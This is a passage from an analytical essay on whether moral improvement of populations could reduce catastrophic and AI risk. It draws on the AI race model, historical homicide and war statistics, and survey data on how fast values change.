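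The effect is smaller over longer periods, however. If we expect 0.1 successful attacks a year, we should expect five in fifty years. Halving that rate nearly halves the chance of a successful attack in the first year, but lowers the chance over fifty years only from 99.3% to 91.8%. Delaying an attack is useful mainly if better defences are on the way.

### Would a kinder population contain fewer destroyers?

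A programme that improves the average person only slightly might greatly reduce the number of extreme people. Suppose, for illustration, that willingness to destroy follows a bell curve, and that only the most extreme person in a million would use the weapon. If everyone's willingness fell by 0.2 SD, the number who would use it would fall by about 63%. Even a shift of 0.05 SD would cut the number by about 22%.

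This calculation is the most hopeful one for plans to improve whole populations, but it depends on the programme improving the most dangerous people as much as everyone else. Someone who hates humanity or has murderous delusions may be the least likely to respond to a school course or a campaign. The bell curve may also be a poor fit at the extremes, where particular events and illnesses could matter more than ordinary differences in character.

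Milan Ćirković, who earlier helped make the case for voluntary moral enhancement, thinks a more direct approach could work. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual or what made them that way. Its membership changes, and totalitarianism may be an important reason people join it. Some people adopt a totalitarian movement's contempt for life, while others suffer under such a regime and come to despise humanity.

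Ćirković names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes opposing totalitarian regimes and ideologies, and trying to deradicalise people they have damaged. He accepts that this might not reduce the residual to zero, but thinks it could gain time.

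He also warns that surveillance could make matters worse. Bostrom's main answer to easily made weapons is policing thorough enough to stop nearly every attack while it is being prepared. If such policing pushed a country towards totalitarianism, it could create more of the people it was meant to catch. In the simple model of independent attackers, if a system stops half of all attacks but doubles the number of attackers, as many attacks succeed as before.

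Ćirković is right that the residual needn't stay the same size, but he doesn't estimate how many people totalitarianism radicalises, or how many of them could be won back. His main example, Ye, is a character in a novel, and her chief collaborator is an American billionaire whom radical ecological ideas, rather than a totalitarian state, have turned against humanity. Even if fewer dictatorships would mean fewer destroyers, reducing the number of dictatorships could take decades.

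### When a few rivals face each other

Some dangers come from a handful of powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom imagines two nuclear states in a world where whoever attacks first can destroy the other's weapons and survive. Even if neither wants a war, each may attack because it fears that the other will.

He thinks a change in preferences could help a great deal here. The situation would be much less alarming if the two states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is hard, but easier than changing nearly every member of the apocalyptic residual.

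A race to build superintelligent AI could put developers in a similar position. The leader might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to someone who would take greater risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

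Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a catastrophe.

The simplest case is two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by a margin d. To overtake it, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − d. If the rival lets the leader win instead, it can expect a value of (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when

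s − d > (1 − e)s

which is the same as s > d/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only d/e, or full safety if d is at least as large as e.

If one of two teams has a lead of 0.2 and the enmity between them is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, so halving enmity removes a quarter of the risk in this example. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win, which would remove the remaining risk.

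Real developers may not know how to make a system completely safe, however much they are willing to give up for safety. Enmity is also not simply a moral fault, because people who care deeply about humanity have good reason to fear a rival's victory if that rival is likely to set up a permanent dictatorship. Greater concern for future generations could make them race harder. Mutual trust lowers enmity, as does confidence that the other side would use its victory decently, but general kindness towards strangers may produce neither.

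Openness doesn't necessarily help either. In the model, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that cutting safety a little would put it ahead.

### When almost everyone gains

The third kind of danger arises when a great many people do something slightly harmful. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of 1% or less would tempt half of humanity, and notes that most people give little to global charity.

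Suppose people became more altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% of income to tempt half of them, rather than 1%. This large moral improvement would prevent the catastrophe only if the action saved between 1% and 2%. If it saved less, people would have resisted anyway, and if it saved more, they would still give in. If the possible savings are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100% of income, doubling people's resistance prevents the catastrophe in only 10% of cases.

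Bostrom may be too pessimistic about the starting point. He acknowledges that people might give up much more to avoid contributing to a disaster than they would give to charity. But the narrow range remains a problem wherever people start.

The nearest AI example may be firms that each save a little money by removing human checks on their AI systems. Changing the incentive would be easier than changing the people. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that safety shouldn't depend on altruism alone, and raises the idea of an "AI danger tax". If removing the checks cost a firm more in tax than it saved, even firms that didn't care about anyone else would have a financial reason to keep them.

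### Accidents and indirect benefits

Some disasters happen without bad motives. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Kinder scientists could have made the same mistake. Unintended goals in an AI system are a similar danger, because well-meaning developers could also create them by mistake.

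Moral improvement could also help indirectly, as Bostrom mentions in a note. If many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger institutions, even if the change were too small to stop individual attackers. This is probably the best argument for improving whole populations, but it holds only when support for a law or treaty is already close to what is needed and governments still have time to act.

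The benefit of any such change also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe linked to AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Cutting the risk by a tenth would lower it by 0.2 percentage points if it starts at 2%, and by 2.5 points if it starts at 25%.

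### Three tests

Any evidence that people can become better has to pass three tests before it counts in favour of a plan for AI safety:

1. Is the change large enough? A 10% fall in the number of destructive people would achieve little if thousands of them could each end civilisation, whereas a 10% fall in hostility between two leading developers might help.
2. Is it fast enough? The change has to happen within two, ten or thirty years, including the time it takes to test a programme and spread it.
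3. Does it reach the people whose choices matter? They may be potential attackers, the leaders of a few companies and states, or voters whose support a law needs. A programme can improve millions of other people and leave the danger almost as it was.

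## Has violence fallen because people became better?

The fall in killing is the best-known evidence that whole populations can improve. Western Europeans are ten to fifty times less likely to be murdered than their fifteenth-century ancestors were. It is much less clear that people's values have improved along with their behaviour, or that either can change quickly enough to reduce the risk from AI.

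### Seven centuries of European homicide

In 1278, royal judges in London recorded 145 killings from the 25 years since their court had last sat. That is about six a year in a city of perhaps 40,000 people, or roughly 15 per 100,000. Most of the killings began as quarrels, two of them after a game of chess.

Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, gathered about 390 estimates of this kind from more than ninety publications. The average is 32 killings per 100,000 people a year for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and 41 for the fifteenth. It then falls to 19, 11, 3.2, 2.6 and finally 1.4 in the twentieth century. The decline began in north-western Europe and reached the south much later:

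| Period | England | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | no data | 56* |
| 16th century | 7 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 24 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 3 | 12* |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

*Homicides per 100,000 people a year. An asterisk marks an average of fewer than five estimates.*

The total fall is enormous but the speed is not. England went from 23 to about 1 in roughly 500 years. If the rate fell by the same percentage every year, that percentage was

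1 − (1/23)^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

At that speed, killings fall by about 1% in two years, 3% in five years, 6% in ten and 17% in thirty. Scandinavia was much faster for a while, with one of the steepest long declines in the record. Its average dropped from 24 to 3 in about a century, or 2% a year. Even at that rate, killings fall by only 19% in ten years and 46% in thirty.

The trend can also reverse. *Modernity Strikes Back?* (Eisner, 2008) describes how robbery, assault and homicide rose across the Western world from about 1960 to the early 1990s. England's average homicide rate rose from 0.7 to 1.2 between the last two periods in the table. At the long-run pace of decline, undoing that rise would take more than 80 years.

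### How much of the decline is real?

The medieval figures are less reliable than they look in the table. Hardly any English records that could yield a homicide rate survive from between about 1350 and 1559, so the drop from 23 to 7 is almost entirely undocumented. A famous estimate of 110 per 100,000 for medieval Oxford comes from four years of coroners' records in a town of about 6,000 people. The historian who calculated it had six years of records but left out the two years with the fewest killings because he thought their records were incomplete.

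A similar choice matters even more in Nuremberg. One researcher used only the years in which the city's records mention a killing, and got rates between 20 and 65. If we also include the years in which the records list other crimes but no killings, the average rate over 80 years is 7.5. The clerks may have failed to record some killings. But if historians discard low figures as incomplete and keep high ones, the Middle Ages will look violent even if they were not.

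Population figures are just as unreliable. An older estimate puts the population of the English county of Sussex in the late sixteenth century at about 28,000, and a newer one puts it at 103,000. Using the newer estimate lowers the homicide rate from about 10 to 3 per 100,000 people.

Homicide rates based on trials could also be far too low for early periods. In Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten led to a suspect appearing in court. Better medicine doesn't account for the decline. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for at least a day after the attack, and modern doctors could have saved most of them. That might halve a homicide rate, but it can't explain a twentyfold fall. Most historians also think medicine made little difference to the survival of wounded people before the late nineteenth century, when most of the decline was already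 over.

The criticism leaves intact a narrower claim, that killing became less common in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in several places with fairly continuous records, including Kent, Amsterdam, Stockholm and Frankfurt. Part of the later fall in Stockholm reflects a narrower legal definition of manslaughter, but the general decline is hard to dispute.

The estimate of speed also holds, because the Kent series starts in 1560 and doesn't depend on medieval records. It shows a roughly tenfold fall over a little more than 400 years, or between 0.5% and 0.6% a year. Kent's population figures are rough too, but they would have to be badly wrong for the fall to have been fast.

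### Which of the causes would count as better values?

Most explanations start from the work of the German sociologist Norbert Elias. As rulers built stronger states, they stopped their subjects from settling disputes by force. As trade grew, people came to depend on more strangers and had more to lose from a fight. Elias thought that people living under these conditions gradually learned foresight and self-control.

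Strong courts, like the police patrols in Ceará, change behaviour without necessarily changing values. Trade reduces violence mostly through self-interest, since a merchant who kills a customer loses the business. Self-control is a change in the person and may last for some time when nobody is enforcing the law, but it isn't the same as caring about others. A self-controlled man is less likely to stab someone over a game of chess, but he may be better at the months of patient work needed to make a pathogen.

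Eisner also finds that killings by members of the elite fell by a larger proportion than other killings. This may be because kings disarmed their nobles, or because nobles came to think it shameful to kill over an insult. Either way, this is a precedent for powerful people improving faster than everyone else, though it took generations.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the decline famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He accepts the explanations based on states and trade, and adds the growing influence of women, wider contact with other people's lives through reading and travel, and the habit of reasoning about violence as a problem to solve. Contact and reasoning come closest to moral improvement in the demanding sense, because they change what people care about or believe to be right. Pinker relies on them mainly to explain later reforms, such as the end of judicial torture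 and slavery, rather than the early fall in murder.

These theories are hard to test against one another. If strong states were enough, homicide rates should have been similar throughout Italy once it became a single kingdom. Yet in the early 1880s the rate was 45 per 100,000 in the district of Palermo and under 4 in the district of Milan. Defenders of the strong-state theory can answer that the new state had much less power in Sicily than its laws gave it.

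The rise after 1960 is a bigger problem for Elias's theory, because it happened while European states were expanding and trade was growing. Some of his followers call the period a "decivilizing process". Eisner replies that this could be just another name for the rise in violence. Criminologists offer many other explanations, but these often contradict one another. For example, some blame too much welfare, while others blame too little.

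Eisner tentatively suggests that people's shared ideals of how to live changed from those that schools, families and churches had passed on. Both the long decline in violence before 1960 and the rise after it came mainly from changes in fighting between men in public places, where ideals of manly conduct should matter most. If he is right, changes in values have both reduced violence and increased it. He had warned in an earlier article that most theories about the long decline were devised after the fact.

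Lead exposure is one cause of violence that has nothing to do with people's values. Lead damages children's brains and can leave them more impulsive. The United States gradually removed it from petrol starting in the 1970s, and crime fell in the 1990s, when the first children to grow up with less lead were reaching the ages at which people commit most violent crime.

*The lead-crime hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) combines 542 estimates from 24 studies and finds that publication bias had exaggerated the effect of lead on crime. After correcting for this, it estimates that a 10% reduction in lead lowers crime by about 0.9%, and that cleaner air and petrol may explain between 7% and 28% of the fall in American homicide. That is a large benefit from a policy that did not require people to become more virtuous. It was also slow to arrive, because a toddler protected from lead takes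 another fifteen or twenty years to reach the peak age for violence.

None of these causes bears directly on the people who matter most for AI risk. The decline in Europe was mostly in fatal brawls. People who want to destroy civilisation, or who run companies in a dangerous race, have quite different motives, and we can learn little about how common those motives are from a fall in brawling.

### Has war declined?

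War resembles the dangers of AI more than murder does, because war depends on governments that fear and distrust each other. No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since the 1950s. Pinker and others call the period since 1945 the "long peace". They disagree with several statisticians about whether it shows a real change or luck.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tests the possibility of luck. He uses a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each of which killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Two simple rules fit the list well. New wars start at a constant average rate of about one every two years, and their sizes follow a power law:

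Pr(x) ∝ x^(−1.53)

where x is the number of battle deaths. Under this rule, wars that kill at least 100,000 people are only about 3.4 times rarer than wars that kill at least 10,000. One enormous war can therefore outweigh dozens of others, and long stretches without one are normal.

Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, he simulated many alternative histories. Each simulation kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real list, so wars had no built-in tendency to become less deadly over time. In 62% of these histories, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one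 after 1940.

He then estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before chance became an unlikely explanation. An earlier version of his analysis gave a range of 100 to 140 years. If no large war had broken out after 2003, that point would have come only a few decades sooner. The war between Russia and Ukraine is far above the threshold for a large war, so that shorter wait is no longer possible.

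Clauset's result is compatible with a real decline in war. Large wars became half as frequent after 1940, but his method can't distinguish a real improvement of that size from luck. He concludes that a change may have happened but can't have been dramatic. This is a problem for AI safety, because even if some programme of moral improvement halved the rate of large wars tomorrow, it would take generations to confirm this from the number of wars.

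If wars still follow the same pattern as in the past, the chance of one at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any 100 years, or about 5% in any ten years.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from almost the same data, again 95 wars but from 1816 to 2007. They model the sizes of all the wars, rather than mainly the largest, and look for a change-point, a date at which the distribution of sizes shifts. The most likely date is 1950. According to Science Norway, Nygård says the wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

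The date of the break is quite uncertain. The team's first analysis pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told the Norwegian research magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the periods before and after it clearly differ.

Both analyses can be right. Clauset asks whether the shortage of large wars would be surprising if nothing had changed, and Nygård and colleagues ask which date best divides the wars into two groups that differ in how large the wars were. A moderate change could easily show up in the second test but not the first.

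The evidence also depends on how deaths are measured. Clauset counts absolute deaths and objects to dividing them by the world's population, because this assumes that more people in Canada would mean more violence in a war in Yemen. But estimating a person's risk of dying in a war requires dividing by population, and doing so strengthens the evidence for a decline.

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the writer Nassim Taleb challenge the long peace more broadly, arguing that the greatest wars are so rare and so deadly that seventy years without one provide almost no evidence about the underlying danger. Pinker answers that his book discussed this property of wars and never ruled out another catastrophic one. He adds that he was describing the past rather than forecasting, and that much of his evidence concerns other kinds of violence, such as murder and torture, for which the numbers are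 less erratic. These answers are fair, but they limit the book's use for AI safety, which needs some assurance about the next few decades.

Even if war has really declined, the cause need not be that people became better. Leaders may have feared nuclear weapons, or their countries may have had more to lose from interrupted trade. Clauset, as quoted by University of Colorado Boulder (2018), says that human choices shape particular wars but that the international system limits how far individuals or coalitions can change the long-run pattern.

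### More wars and fewer murders

Uppsala University's researchers counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most since their records begin in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year. Meanwhile, murder in the United States was falling faster than ever recorded. Because these trends moved in opposite directions, they can't both measure whether humanity became morally better.

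Lopez and Boxerman (2026), in *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, found that the homicide rate in 35 large American cities was 21% lower in 2025 than in 2024, with declines in 31 of the cities. The average rate fell 44% in four years, from 18.6 per 100,000 in 2021 to 10.4 in 2025. Asher (2026) reports in *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables* that murders in a sample of 590 police agencies fell another 17% in the first half of 2026.

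News reports disagree about whether the national homicide rate is tied for the lowest since 1936 or since 1900. In January 2026, Lopez and Boxerman predicted a rate of about 4.0 per 100,000, which would have been the lowest in any police or public health data since 1900. The FBI's final figure in August was 4.1. Axios' *FBI* (2026) reports that this ties with 1955 and 1956 as the lowest rate since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. Fox 10 Phoenix's *US homicide rate falls to 75-year low as violent crime declines* (2026) describes the same tie as the lowest rate since 1900.

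The "75 years" in that headline seems to be rounded, because 1956 was only 69 years before 2025. ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026) has the more accurate headline. Asher says "since at least 1960" because he uses a series that starts then.

These claims are compatible. In the FBI's figures, no year since national records began had a lower murder rate than 2025, but two years in the 1950s matched it. Other sources put the previous low slightly higher. Economist Writing Every Day's *The US Homicide Rate in 2025 May Have Been the Lowest Ever* combines two datasets and gives a previous low of 4.4 per 100,000, in 1955, 1957 and 2014, which would make 2025 the outright record. Because the sources count killings differently, a gap of 0.3 per 100,000 is too small to settle whether 2025 broke the record or tied it.

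Nobody has established why the rate fell. Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, told reporters that the cause was unclear because murder was falling in cities with very different policing, economies and politicians. Local programmes, including therapy for violent young men, may have contributed, but no single city's programme can explain a fall almost everywhere.

The speed of the fall is evidence against a change in character as the main cause. At England's long-run pace, a fall of 44% would take more than 90 years. New generations can't account for it either. After four years, only a fifth of people aged 15 to 34 are new to that age group. Even if that group committed all murders, spread evenly over those ages, and none of the newcomers ever killed anyone, homicide would fall by only 20%. Most of the fall must have come from people already in the group who stopped killing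 or never started.

Many young men may have changed their minds, but if Americans had generally become kinder, other kinds of cruelty should have fallen too. In the cities for which Lopez and Boxerman have figures, reported gun assaults fell by 22% in 2025 and robberies by 23%, while domestic violence fell by only 2% and sexual assault did not fall at all. Victims don't always report these crimes, so changes in reporting might hide some improvement at home. Still, the pattern suggests a change in guns, street crime or the risk of getting caught more than it suggests that people became kinder.

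In 2020, the FBI recorded its largest one-year increase in US murders. Like the killings during the police strike in Ceará, the increase came too suddenly for a collapse in morals to be a likely cause.

Behaviour can therefore improve a great deal even within the two years that the shortest AI forecasts allow. This is much more encouraging for plans to reduce violence by changing circumstances than for plans that need people's values to improve. No government can repeat the American fall on purpose, though, until somebody finds out what caused it.

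## How fast do a population's values change?

A population's values usually change slowly. Most surveys suggest that they change mainly because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. A few attitudes have changed much faster, most famously American views of same-sex marriage, but some of these have recently begun to change back. Behavior can change far faster than values usually do. Murder in large American cities fell by 44% in four years, probably without much change in what Americans value.

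### Do adults change their minds?

Sociologists explain changes in public opinion with two main models. In the active updating model, adults revise their views in response to what they see and hear, and keep the new view until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, people form their views by early adulthood. A shocking news story may change how they answer a question for a while, but they later return to their usual answer. If most adults' views are settled, a population changes mainly through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones with different views come of age.

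Asking people the same question twice can't separate these models, because someone who gives a new answer may have had a change of heart or may just have ticked the wrong box. Asking a third time helps. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Suppose a woman answers no and then yes. If she really changed her mind, she will probably say yes again. If one of the two answers was a passing mood, her third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. The researchers predict the third answer, y₃, from the earlier two:

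y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people are. The important number is φ, the weight on the second answer. It is 0.5 if all changes are temporary and approaches 1 if they last.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of them, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change, which is probably too few. If everyone who truly changed their mind kept the new answer and the rest split evenly, then 37 people truly changed their minds, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

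The pattern was similar across all 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. 40% of them showed no sign of lasting change. For most, the researchers estimated that less than 1% of the population changed lastingly in two years, and the estimate was never above 5%. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under showed lasting change. Gay rights were the most striking exception, with evidence of lasting change on all six questions.

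In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) checked the result with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They analysed the same 183 questions separately for three overlapping groups of respondents, which produced 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were unclear. The updating model fitted better in every group for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars rather than moral opinions.

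Each group took part for only four years, however, and slow changes are hard to see in that time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six much longer surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes and values. It found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

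Lersch's finding is good news for anyone who hopes to persuade adults, but it doesn't show that populations change faster than Kiley and Vaisey thought. For example, if every generation became more trusting at forty, a country's average level of trust could still stay the same for centuries.

### The arithmetic of generations

Suppose that 1.5% of adults die each year and the same number come of age, and that the newcomers are 20 percentage points more likely to hold some view than the people they replace. The share of adults who hold it then rises by

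0.015 × 20 = 0.3 points a year

At that rate, opinion would move by 0.6 points in two years, 3 points in ten and 9 points in thirty. Even if the newcomers differed by 60 points, an extraordinary gap between generations, opinion would move by less than 2 points in two years.

Persuasion can shift opinion faster than this even when few people change their minds. If 1% of adults made a lasting change every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 0.5 percentage points a year. Usually people move in both directions, and most of the effect cancels out.

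The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led the World Values Survey for many years, argued that generations differ because people who grow up taking their survival for granted tend to become more tolerant and to put more weight on individual freedom. Because he thought childhood shapes values most, he expected a society's prevailing values to change 40 to 50 years after it becomes materially secure. If AI made a poor country rich in 2030, his theory would predict the full effect on its values in about 2070 or 2080.

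*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) measured people's acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce on a scale from 0 to 1. Across fifty societies, the average rose by 0.10 over about 17 years. In eleven rich societies with a longer record, it rose by 0.20 in 27 years, or less than a hundredth of the scale per year. Support for gender equality rose half as much in those eleven societies. The figures are useful as a measure of speed because the paper describes these as the values that changed fastest, even though many people would deny that greater acceptance of abortion or divorce is a moral improvement.

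In *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (2017), Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart argue that conformity could explain why some norms change much faster than one generation replaces another. At first, people who privately favour a new norm keep quiet to fit in. Once enough others openly accept it, people fit in by accepting it too, so the pressure to conform starts to speed up the change it had been slowing. Their main examples are norms about gender equality and sexual orientation.

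### Same-sex marriage, the fast case

Few moral opinions have changed as quickly as American support for same-sex marriage, which Gallup has polled since 1996. The table combines the yearly series from Gallup (2023) with later results from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The figure for 2025 comes from Financial Radars' *American Views Are Shifting on Same-Sex Marriage* (2026).

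| Year | Support (%) | Year | Support (%) | Year | Support (%) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1996 | 27 | 2011 | 53 | 2020 | 67 |
| 1999 | 35 | 2012 | 50 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2004 | 42 | 2013 | 53 | 2022 | 71 |
| 2005 | 37 | 2014 | 55 | 2023 | 71 |
| 2006 | 42 | 2015 | 60 | 2024 | 69 |
| 2007 | 46 | 2016 | 61 | 2025 | 68 |
| 2008 | 40 | 2017 | 64 | 2026 | 65 |
| 2009 | 40 | 2018 | 67 | | |
| 2010 | 44 | 2019 | 63 | | |

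*Share of American adults who think the law should recognise same-sex marriages. Where Gallup asked more than once in a year, the table gives the May result. In 2006 it gives the higher of two results from differently worded questions.*

Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so many of the small movements are noise, but the long rise is not. Support grew by 44 points in 26 years, or 1.7 points a year. Between 2009 and 2018 it grew by 27 points, or 3 points a year, which is ten times the speed in the example of cohort replacement.

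New generations can explain only a minority of the rise. In 2015, 71% of adults under 30 and 41% of those aged 65 or over supported same-sex marriage, according to PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), which draws on a decade of large surveys. If the gap were 30 points and 1.5% of adults were replaced each year, new generations would have added about 12 points in 26 years, roughly a quarter of the rise. Even a 50-point gap would account for less than half. Most of the rest must have come from adults changing their minds, or at least changing their answers to surveys.

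The older respondents provide more direct evidence. In 2025, 61% of people aged 65 or over were in favour. These people were 55 or over in 2015, when support was 48% among those aged 50 to 64 and 41% among those over 65. Their support therefore seems to have risen by at least 13 points in ten years, at an age when the settled model predicts very little change.

Inglehart's explanation only partly fits this case. Support rose by just over 3 points a year between 2009 and 2013, but by 2 points a year between 2013 and 2022. If conformity takes over once a norm has majority support, the rise should have accelerated after about 2013. The turning point might come well before a majority, or at different times in different communities, but either would make the theory harder to test.

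Another explanation, which Kiley and Vaisey suggest, is that gay rights were constantly in the news, and many voters may reconsider their position on such a prominent issue when political leaders change theirs. Americans also became much more willing to legalise marijuana over the same period, but the researchers attribute most of the recent change on that issue to new generations. A generally liberal mood therefore can't fully explain why views on marriage changed so fast.

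AI now gets enough attention that public opinion about regulating it could also change quickly. But supporting a particular law is a much smaller change than becoming more altruistic, and legalizing same-sex marriage required no sacrifice from most of its supporters.

### When attitudes go into reverse

Americans' support for same-sex marriage has fallen by 6 points since 2023. According to Gallup, the share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell faster, from 71% to 64% between 2022 and 2023. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) reports that support for laws protecting LGBTQ people from discrimination rose from 71% in 2015 to 80% in 2022, then fell to 68% by 2026, more than erasing the gain.

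In Gallup's polls, Republicans account for most of the decline. Their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor at Gallup, thinks the 2024 election campaign may have contributed (Lotz, 2026, *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*). Some of the fall could also come from people joining or leaving the party rather than changing their views. The size of the decline is uncertain because PRRI put Republican support at 49% in 2025, up from 34% in 2015. PRRI interviewed more than 22,000 people that year, while Gallup interviewed about 1,000 for its 2026 poll, so PRRI's estimate for a single party should be less noisy.

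The change among young people matters more for the long run. Between 2015 and 2025, support for same-sex marriage rose among older Americans but fell from 71% to 67% among those under 30. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 30 points to 6. If 1.5% of the population is replaced each year, a 6-point gap raises average support by only 0.09 points a year, so new generations can no longer be counted on to raise it much.

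Nobody has a good explanation yet for why young men have become less supportive of gay rights. In *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) agree that the drop is notable, but reject the two usual explanations, that young men have become more religious or more conservative.

### Did people only learn to give better answers?

Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes that people may not admit to. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. If they are faster when "thin" shares a key with "good" and "fat" with "bad" than when the pairings are swapped, their score indicates a bias in favour of thin people. The test gives people less room to control their answers, as the psychologist Benedek Kurdi explains in the University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025).

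*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) analysed more than 7.1 million tests that Americans took on a public website between 2007 and 2020. Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone. This is good evidence that people had done more than learn to hide their prejudice. But implicit bias about age, disability and body weight hardly changed, even though people reported less prejudice on all six topics.

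The test-takers were volunteers, younger and more liberal than Americans in general. The researchers adjusted for changes in who took part, but this can't make the sample random. Psychologists also disagree about how well an individual's score predicts behaviour, although averages over large groups are more reliable.

These data also provide an unusually clear test of whether moral trends can be projected. Charlesworth had forecast that anti-gay bias would disappear between 2025 and 2045 if it kept falling at the same rate. Forecasts based on the data up to 2016 did well for the next four years but then failed. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) found that bias increased between 2021 and 2024 on every topic tracked. The largest increases were for sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone, where implicit bias rose by 6% to 13% and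 openly stated bias by 10% to 108%. Bias rose most among young people, whose bias had previously fallen the most.

Most of the earlier improvement in implicit attitudes remains. If we set implicit anti-gay bias in 2007 at 100, it had fallen to 35 by 2020, and a 13% increase would bring it back only to about 40. The percentage increases in stated bias look more alarming partly because some of these biases had already become very small.

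### Countries moving apart

Values have also changed in different directions in different parts of the world. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used World Values Survey answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, it calculated every country's average answer and how widely those averages were spread. On 27 of the questions, the averages had moved further apart.

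The spread grew most, by 141%, on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Views on euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and the importance of obedience in children also diverged sharply. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more liberal on these questions, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Most of this divergence had happened by the fifth of the survey's seven rounds, and the gaps then levelled off. But neighbouring countries became more alike, so the world seems to be forming regional blocs of values.

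This divergence is a problem for any plan that relies on humanity coming to share one moral outlook, but less of a problem for an international agreement on AI. Countries diverged most on questions about sex, family and personal freedom, and governments that disagree about divorce can still agree to inspect each other's data centres. To do that, they need to fear the same disaster, or at least share an interest in preventing it.

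### Do people treat one another better than they used to?

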